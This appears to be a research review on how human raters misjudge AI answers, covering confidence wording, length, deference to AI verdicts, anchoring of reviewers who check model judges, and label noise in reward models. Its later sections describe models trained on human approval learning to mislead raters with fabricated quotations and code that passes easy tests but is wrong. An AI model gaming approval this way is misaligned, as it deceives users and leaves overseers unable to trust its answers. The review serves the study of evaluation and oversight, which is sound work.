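Steyvers and colleagues simulated models that state their confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings where the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability. For all three models, readers' confidence in this subset was closer to the model's real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The simulation used existing ratings, and people might respond differently to a model whose wording they had learned to trust over many questions.

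Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and honest wording did not make those answers more accurate. They could infer from the wording that the model was probably wrong, but not which other option was right. This matters less for raters, who can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

### Length and explanation

In the same experiment, readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words, and the typical short one had 34.

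The extra text did not help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. Longer explanations made both right and wrong answers more believable. In signal detection terms, they moved the criterion towards acceptance but did not change sensitivity.

These readers seldom knew enough to find the faulty step in a wrong answer, even when an explanation gave them more steps to check. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Specialists might make better use of a long explanation, so the result applies most directly to raters working outside their own field.

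Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers gave higher overall scores to longer answers, up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves. But they did not assign length at random, and some longer answers probably scored higher because they included a step or detail that shorter ones left out. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence that length itself persuades people.

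### Formatting and citations

Gudibande and colleagues' base model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After it was trained to imitate ChatGPT on the largest set of outputs, that figure rose to 81%, and the share of its outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Tone, layout and the ability to follow instructions all changed together, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of lists on crowdworkers' ratings. As the training data grew, the ratings and the authoritative tone both levelled off early while the match in lists kept improving, which is weak evidence that lists alone did not drive the ratings.

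Public chatbot leaderboards, which rank models by visitors' votes between two answers, have a similar problem, and some try to remove the influence of style statistically. They add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β(s_A − s_B)).

Here, s measures some feature of each answer, such as its length or number of headings, and β is how strongly that feature sways voters. The leaderboard estimates β from all the votes and ranks the models by r alone. If β were 0.3 for each extra heading, an answer with one more heading than an equally good rival would win about 57% of the votes, and the adjustment would remove that advantage.

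The accuracy of the adjustment depends on which effects β captures. If answers with more headings also tend to be more thorough, voters may be rewarding the thoroughness, and removing the effect of headings then takes away credit the model deserved. If voters like an assertive tone and the formula only counts words and headings, the effect of tone stays in r. Style control also doesn't take into account which answers were correct, so it can show that formatting contributed to a model's rank, but not that voters accepted its errors.

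Unlike the other features, citations give a rater a way to check an answer. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study asked for links to official documentation for this reason. But a link can also reassure a rater who never opens it, and some of ChatGPT's errors in that study were links to pages that didn't exist. To separate the effect of checking from the effect of reassurance, an experiment would have to show the same wrong answer with no links, with working links and with invented links, and record which links people opened.

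### Secretly swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold a judgment they have just made. The design comes from research on choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

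Wu recruited 50 people online for what looked like ordinary preference rating. Each person read 20 conversations and picked the better of two replies to each. After ten of these choices, a new page showed only the chosen reply and asked the rater to justify the choice in writing. On four of the ten pages, the reply shown was actually the rejected one, under a heading that said the rater had selected it.

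Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of theirs. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the other explanation, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that people don't hold firmly to their own verdicts and can readily produce reasons for one they never gave. A developer who asks raters to justify their labels, hoping to catch careless work, may therefore collect sensible-sounding reasons for almost any label. The 91% figure is not the rate at which raters accept errors, because the swap exchanged a preferred reply for a less preferred one, and either could have been right or wrong. The swap also didn't change the choice the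 participant had already made.

Wu's participants may have had only a weak hold on their choices because the replies in each pair were close in quality. They agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. People have little reason to remember which reply they just picked if the two seem about equally good. They might notice a swap far more often if one reply were plainly wrong.

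The 91% probably also overstates how many people were unaware. Two language models coded the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the reply was not the one they had selected, so criticism of the reply did not count. Some justifications described the reply the person had originally chosen, and nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some paid participants may have noticed a swap, assumed the website was broken, and preferred not to tell the researcher.

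The sample is also small. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%, which assumes the 200 swaps are independent. They came from only 50 people, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Wu also tested how wrong training labels affect reward models. He took about 160,000 pairs of replies with recorded human preferences, reversed the labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. He then measured the average gap between the models' scores for preferred and rejected replies. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in a small reward model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in a larger one. The share of test pairs that the models ranked correctly changed little at first, falling by less than one percentage point in the smaller model when 10% of the labels were reversed.

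The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose that raters prefer A to B with probability p, and that a share s of the labels is then reversed at random. The recorded preference for A becomes

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p).

As long as s is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p, so the reward model still learns that A is better, but by a smaller margin. A one-point lead, which corresponds to a p of 73%, shrinks to 0.37 points when 30% of the labels are reversed. The lead halves when s is just under 24%, which is between Wu's two measured values. A developer who monitors only the share of correct rankings could miss much of this damage.

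The harm also depended on which labels Wu reversed. Reversing 30% of them did little damage when he chose the pairs with the widest gaps in score, but the signal nearly disappeared when he chose those with the lowest. He then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies. A model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The test measured quality with another reward model, trained on the original labels, rather than with human judgments.

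The swap experiment in Wu's study doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, so combining the study's two parts doesn't show that 91% of labels are corrupt. Over-acceptance is also a different kind of error from random reversal. If most raters prefer an assertive wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns the wrong order, and more labels of the same kind reinforce that order.

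### When style is a fair guide

Raters can have good reason to go by length or confidence. A longer guide may include a step that a shorter one omits, and people who know a subject often write about it more confidently. A rater with two minutes and no specialist knowledge may have nothing better to go on.

How much weight a rater should give a cue such as a confident tone depends on how much more often it appears in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that 60% of the right ones sound confident but only 30% of the wrong ones do. A confident answer is then right 89% of the time and an unconfident one about 70% of the time, so tone is useful information. If right and wrong answers sound confident equally often, a rater should ignore tone, because an answer is 80% likely to be right either way.

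The evidence suggests that a language model's confident wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, summarises earlier work in which models hedged little and reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the assertive answers contained more factual errors than the cautious ones by the researchers' count, though the numbers were small. The main evidence that wording can be a useful guide comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who matched it to the model's internal confidence and found that readers who relied on it then judged better.

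Assertiveness can also vary separately from quality. Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across all answers (0.68), but answers from one commercial model, Command 52B, were less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B at the same level of rated quality. Developers can therefore build a model that people rate highly without making it overconfident.

Length and a confident tone are a poor basis for training labels, even when they are informative cues. A program can easily count words, and a model can easily judge whether a text sounds confident, so developers pay human raters for information beyond these cues. A cue may also stop being informative. If a developer rewards a model for sounding confident, the model can learn to sound that way when it is wrong, and raters who have learned to trust the tone will then accept more errors than before.

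## Do raters defer because a verdict comes from a machine?

Researchers have tested for deference by changing only whether a verdict is attributed to a machine or a person. They have also compared people who see a machine's verdict with people who work unaided, but this comparison can't separate deference to the machine from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. Anchoring also occurs when the suggestion comes from a person.

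### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list that marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an algorithm had. The score was always wrong, either too harsh (four parts were correct, so the work deserved an 8) or too lenient (only one part was correct, so it deserved a 2).

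The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| Suggested score | Average distance when a colleague gave it | Average distance when an algorithm gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

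Teachers corrected less of the harsh error when they thought it came from an algorithm. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, it was 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. The difference for the lenient error was not significant, but its interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. A joint analysis did find that the label mattered more when the score was harsh.

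The checklist made the right grade easy to work out, so the label's effect probably doesn't come from teachers being unsure about the content. Even so, when the suggested score was too low and attributed to a colleague, teachers' grades were on average almost half as far from the right grade as the suggestion was. They were further off still when the colleague's score was too high. Some of that gap may reflect teachers' own standards, such as giving credit for effort or deducting marks for presentation. Nobody graded the work without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was anchoring.

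Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent. Their analysis attributes 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores to the grader's perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility, with some overlap between the two. But teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the AI label lowered their opinion of the grader's ability, a higher opinion of it can't explain why they corrected less of its harsh error. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

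Teachers did rate the grader lower when it was labelled an algorithm. When the score was lenient, they rated the algorithm about two points lower than the colleague on several qualities, on a scale from −5 to +5, although both were said to have given the same work the same score of 5. Most teachers also had reservations about letting AI grade. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. A developer who asks raters whether they trust AI may therefore learn little about whether they defer to it.

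The direction of a model judge's errors matters when a person reviews its scores. A judge that is too harsh gives a good answer a low score, while one that is too lenient lets a wrong answer into the training data as a good example. The AI label made no detectable difference for lenient errors.

### Labels on arguments and predictions

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). Hedrih (2026) reports that the messages moved readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average (*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*). The messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the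 label.

The AI label should have made the messages more persuasive if people gave machines special authority, and less persuasive if they generally distrusted machines. The average could hide both reactions in different readers. A policy message also gives reasons that people can weigh for themselves, whereas a bare score gives them little to judge it by except its source.

Professionals sometimes give a machine too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own observations. But a radiologist and an AI that examine the same X-ray can both mistake the same shadow for a tumour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests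 would be. The experiment didn't vary the stated source, but it counts against the idea that experts simply defer to AI. It is also compatible with the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, because someone can underweight good advice and still be misled by bad advice.

### Suggestions with and without the word "AI"

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, varied whether people saw a suggestion and whether they knew it came from AI. They collected about 7,000 annotations from 350 crowdworkers (410 in the preprint). In the main experiment, people read excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as the influence of family and friends on a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's choices in one of three formats: under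 the words "Suggested tags", under the words "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the form.

The researchers counted a theme as chosen if at least three of the five people picked it. Unaided groups chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, while groups who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. Showing the suggestions therefore raised the figure by at least 41 percentage points, while adding the words "from AI" changed it by at most six. People who saw only the label "Suggested tags" may have guessed that a computer had produced the tags, so the comparison could understate the effect of knowing the source.

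These themes are a matter of interpretation, so agreeing with GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake. With 20 themes to consider, a suggestion can remind a person of one that she overlooked. But the suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Of the 200 excerpts, unaided groups found only four in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while groups who saw the suggestions as text found 19.

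GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. Unaided annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, and those who saw the suggestions averaged between 66 and 79. The aided annotators also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. In the main experiment, they felt more confident in their answers and said they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as everyone else. They adopted most of the suggestions, but they don't seem to have rushed through the work by approving whatever they saw.

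### Judging before or after the machine

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people are better at resisting a wrong verdict if they have already formed their own. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three criminal cases. The witness statements in each case pointed towards guilt or innocence, and a fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

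Everyone judged each case once with the AI's verdict hidden and once with it visible, when they could confirm or change it. One group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, and the other gave it afterwards. The table shows how many were right about the third case.

| Step | Judged before seeing the AI's verdict | Saw the AI's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the verdict off the screen | 66% | 37% |
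| Decision to confirm or change the verdict | 43% | 34% |

People who judged first were much more accurate than the other group until they saw the AI's verdict. Their accuracy then fell from 66% to 43%, and the remaining nine-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 participants (17%) accepted the AI's wrong verdict. The paper's counts show that about 45% neither matched the AI nor followed the witnesses, so they must have chosen "medium", an option the researchers had included to catch indecision. This looks more like anchoring than obedience. The participants could see that something was wrong with the AI's verdict, but it still moved their answers away from the one the evidence supported.

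In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases with clearer evidence and gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong about three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong verdict put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong verdict shifted the averages nine or ten points towards it, but they stayed well on the correct side of 50. About a fifth to a quarter of each group accepted at least one wrong verdict, whichever order they had worked in.

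The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they show the effect of seeing a wrong verdict but not whether it mattered that the verdict came from an AI. The participants were also members of the public, with nothing at stake in the decision. Agudo and colleagues contrast their results with a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, which officials disagree with only 3.2% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often officials accept errors, since nobody knows what they would have decided unaided. They also have a practical reason to agree, because a second person has to approve any change they make.

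### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when disagreeing takes extra effort. The researchers showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had actually prepared themselves, and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. Half of the participants could reject a figure just by marking it incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

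People who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but that difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for people's characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work moved their response criterion towards acceptance and left their sensitivity about the same. Every figure had the same AI label, so the label can't explain why this group accepted more of them.

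Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those who thought well of AI accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures, but caught enough wrong ones to be more accurate overall.

The sceptics' advantage depends partly on how many figures were wrong. Beck and colleagues scored people on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures, so being ready to reject figures helped. With an AI that was right nine times in ten, the same readiness could have lowered their accuracy. Sceptics may also differ from enthusiasts in ways the survey didn't measure. The results roughly match those of the Greek experiment, where the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were confident with technology. But the teachers in that experiment as a whole distrusted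 AI and still deferred to its harsh scores.

Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong had no measurable effect on how participants treated the rest. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth also made no clear difference, though the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the technical definitions, and only 21% of participants accepted it, despite its AI label. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't measure anchoring, but participants were clearly responding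 to whether they could check a figure.

### Checking a model judge after seeing its verdict

Developers often use a model judge to score thousands of answers and then ask people to review a sample of its verdicts. Reviewers who see each verdict before deciding for themselves will adopt some they would otherwise have disagreed with. If they agree with 90% of the verdicts, a developer who concludes that the model judge is 90% accurate may therefore be overestimating its accuracy.

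Let *a* be the share of verdicts that a reviewer would have agreed with unaided, and *k* the share of the remaining verdicts that she accepts because she saw them first. If seeing a verdict never makes her disagree with one she would have agreed with, then

observed agreement = a + k(1 − a).

Suppose a reviewer working unaided would agree with 80 of a model judge's 100 verdicts. If she goes along with half of the other 20 once she sees them, the observed agreement is 90%. The judge's apparent error rate falls from 20% to 10%, although its verdicts are the same. The developer can't recover the unaided agreement rate from the 90% alone, because a reviewer who would agree with 67% of the verdicts unaided and go along with 70% of the rest would also produce about 90%.

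Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that *k* can be large. Unaided groups chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested themes, and groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. By this formula, people adopted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions that they would not have made themselves. The task had no single right answer, and *k* may be much smaller where people can easily spot a mistake.

Schroeder and colleagues also measured the effect on the models' F1 scores. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model also chose, and equals 1 when the two sets match exactly. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an openly available model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people reviewed its suggestions. For one theme, trust in community organisations,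 GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The higher scores alone would have made both models look good at the task.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same verdict. The share of GPT-4's suggested themes that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions in advance. Much of the agreement in the second case came from the highlighting, so it could mislead developers, who usually take agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected pre-filled labels made more systematic errors, while people who labelled unaided made more random ones. A majority vote can cancel out random errors, but not an error that most of the reviewers took from the same source.

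*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on the use of model judges, warns that developers sometimes feed reviewers' corrections back into the model judge as examples. If reviewers missed an error because they were anchored by the model's verdict, the model judge receives its own mistake back as a human-approved example. The essay cites Agudo and colleagues as evidence that people in this position usually agree blindly, but this overstates the result, because only about one in six accepted the wrong verdict in the first experiment. Even a reviewer who doesn't agree blindly can still inflate agreement figures, since the model's verdict can sway her in close cases. Using a second model as the reviewer may not avoid the problem, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores make model judges less independent too.

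To measure a model judge's accuracy, developers need people to label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in models' responses, had six people label 90 responses, with two people labelling each one independently. The people agreed with the model judge 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for the model judge and 0.76 between people. Agreement between people shows how much agreement the task allows. If everyone had seen the model judge's verdicts first, both rates of agreement would probably have been higher and of little use.

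Independent labels also contain errors. The essay on model judges points out that people find it hard to give one score to a long answer under a complicated rubric, and that they change their criteria as they go. When a tired reviewer disagrees with a model judge, the model judge may be right, so independent labels can understate its accuracy. It helps to have an expert settle the disagreements, provided she doesn't know which verdict came from the model.

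Developers who only want good labels, and don't need to know how accurate the model judge is, have less reason to hide its verdicts. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 63% of people who had seen the AI's verdicts were right about both cases the AI got right, compared with 35% of people who hadn't. The larger second experiment did not confirm this advantage. The value of any such advantage depends on how often the model judge is right and how easily people can catch its mistakes.

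### How much the label explains

In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw a harsh score missed the deserved grade by 1.58 points, and the AI label accounted for 0.2 to 0.3 of those points, or between an eighth and a fifth. When the score was lenient, the label's effect was too small to detect. In the annotation experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, naming AI as the source made a difference of at most six points, while showing the suggestions made a difference of more than 40. The label on policy messages had no measurable effect. These results shouldn't be averaged because the tasks and measures differ, but in each case the AI label explains only a small part of what people accepted, or none of it.

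Anchoring probably explains more of the deference than the verdict's source does, at least where people see a verdict before giving their own. Schroeder and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this, although some of the apparent anchoring may be useful reminding. How hard an error is to recognise can matter as much. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 18% of the wrong figures when the error was a simple slip and 69% when spotting it required understanding the rules, though both kinds carried the same label.

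None of these experiments varied the stated author of a language model's answer while raters marked it right or wrong, so they provide only indirect evidence about ordinary rating work. Most raters know that every answer they see comes from a model. Knowing this might make them more lenient or stricter with all the answers, but it can't by itself explain why they miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

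## Did training on human approval make models better at misleading raters?

A developer who trains a model on human approval can raise its ratings without making it right more often. Suppose that a share q of the model's answers are right, that raters accept a share h of the right answers, and that they accept a share f of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). Then

approval = q·h + (1 − q)·f.

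If half of a model's answers are right, and raters accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, approval is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 65% of them, approval rises to 72.5%, although the model is right no more often than before.

The formula also suggests that such a change could reinforce itself. Replacing ten wrong answers in every hundred with right ones adds 10 × (h − f) approvals, which is four when f is 40% but only one and a half when f is 65%. As a model gets better at passing off wrong answers, replacing them with right ones adds less reward. It adds none if whoever supplies the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

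In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on stand-ins for human approval and asked people to judge the models' answers. People accepted far more wrong answers from the models after this training than before it. Other researchers have since found faults in the training, so it is doubtful how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

### Two tasks and three rewards

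The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues reduced the four options for each question to two, the right answer and the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model had to write a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as right only if it passed every test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

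The researchers started with two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained each model to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise its reward score.

They trained the reading model in two ways. One used a general reward model trained on about 39,000 choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard. The other used a task-specific reward model trained on the verdicts of people who judged arguments about QuALITY questions without a time limit.

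The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters check code. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. Passing those tests correlated with a rater's verdict (0.59) almost as strongly as a second rater's verdict did (0.63), and more strongly than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

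### The raters and their pay

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing website. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. After each person judged ten practice arguments, the researchers dropped those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept ten after dropping those who cheated or were careless. The raters they kept were probably better at resisting wrong answers than the full group they hired.

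In the reading task, raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so raters could only search it. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the code. The website blocked copying to stop them from pasting the program into ChatGPT. No rater judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

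Raters earned $3 for a right verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also stated how confident they were that the model's answer was right, on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so they recorded "unsure" as a rejection.

In the programming task, a right verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Raters could therefore maximize their expected pay by always claiming full confidence in the verdict that seemed more likely. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and they warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities.

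### More approval, same accuracy

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were mistaken | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Task-specific verdicts (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
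| Two easy tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The rises in the last column are 23.5, 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the last two as "24.1%" and "18.3%", which can be misread as relative increases. Gizmodo's *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows* said that people were 24 percent more likely to approve a wrong answer, but a rise from 41.0% to 65.1% makes them 59% more likely to do so.

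The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the higher rate. The comparison is especially clean for the reading task because each question had only one wrong option. The model therefore gave the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument changed.

Each of these rates is based on about 100 questions. If every question gave one independent verdict before training and one after, the margin of error on each rise would be about 13 points either way. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Mistakes became more common for 71% of the raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. With only ten programmers, the programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

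The other columns show where the extra approval came from. Approval consists of right and wrong answers that raters accepted. Mistaken verdicts consist of wrong answers that they accepted and right answers that they rejected. It follows that, as shares of all answers,

change in wrong answers accepted = ½ × (change in approval + change in mistaken verdicts − change in correctness).

Wen and colleagues found that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. By the formula, wrong answers therefore account for ½ × (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) = 9.3 of the 9.4 points of extra approval. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen an improvement.

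If we assume that correctness did not change in the other two setups, wrong answers explain the whole gain in programming. They explain more than the whole gain with the task-specific reward, because raters accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer right ones.

In signal detection terms, this is mainly a loss of sensitivity, since raters did not accept noticeably more correct answers. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They did worse because the answers had become harder to judge, not because the raters themselves had changed, although the paper describes the result as a weakening of people's ability to evaluate.

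### Did raters stop checking?

The programmers worked at least as hard at checking the trained model's programs as the starting model's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the starting model, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs. This rules out the explanation that they put less work into checking those, perhaps because the programs looked finished.

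This is also an awkward case of automation bias, because these raters did search for evidence, and what they found misled them. The reading task is less clear. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so the time they spent doesn't show whether their effort changed.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, to test whether the flawed rewards caused the effect or any reinforcement learning would have. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. People judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

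The control supports the idea that the flawed rewards taught the models to mislead, but the evidence is weaker for the reading task than for programming. The control did not reward the reading model for arguing well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure", which counted as rejection. Part of the low false positive rate may therefore reflect poor arguments rather than better judgment by raters. In programming, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

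### How the wrong answers got through

In the reading task, the model invented evidence before training and became better at it afterwards. One question asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, and the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more funds. Before training, it gave a loose argument about publishers' income. After training, it gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and figures for the gains to the British and Australian economies. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated.

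The starting model sometimes defended one option and then drifted into defending the other, which helped raters spot wrong answers. After training, its arguments were more consistent and had less obvious logical faults. It also made better use of real quotations that seemed to favour the wrong answer. This is hard to catch in three minutes, because searching the passage for a quotation only confirms that it is there. The rater would also have to find the other lines that change its meaning.

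Programs from the trained model often passed every test a rater wrote, usually three to five, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test. In one problem, a cinema clerk who starts with no cash has to give change to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The starting model's program looked up the previous two people in the queue without checking that there were any, and raters quickly saw the mistake. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five of the rater's tests.

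Training also made the code harder to read. The wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled loops and conditions. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's only 26.8%. The rater rejected the starting model's program because its layout made the error easy to find, but accepted the trained model's after it passed all of her tests.

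Some of these changes are improvements, since it is better for a program to handle short inputs without crashing and to solve the easy cases. Raters also had good reason to use easy tests. Passing them is useful evidence that a program works if someone wrote it to solve the whole problem, but much weaker evidence if it came from a model that was rewarded for passing easy tests.

The models could have misled raters without intending to. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model trained on human approval, the probe did little better than chance. The model with the trigger had learned two ways of behaving, and the earlier probes could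 detect the switch between them. The approval-trained model may have had no such switch, and its internal activity may not have represented its programs as wrong.

### What the training left out

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this experiment and first reran its code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they also found that about 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original researchers had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

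*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), published in the blog-post track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, traces this to missing information. During training, the code cut the stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to answer the question unambiguously. It answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These figures rely on a model's judgment, but GPT-4o chose the right option at least 92% of the time when it had the full story, so it understood the material reasonably well.

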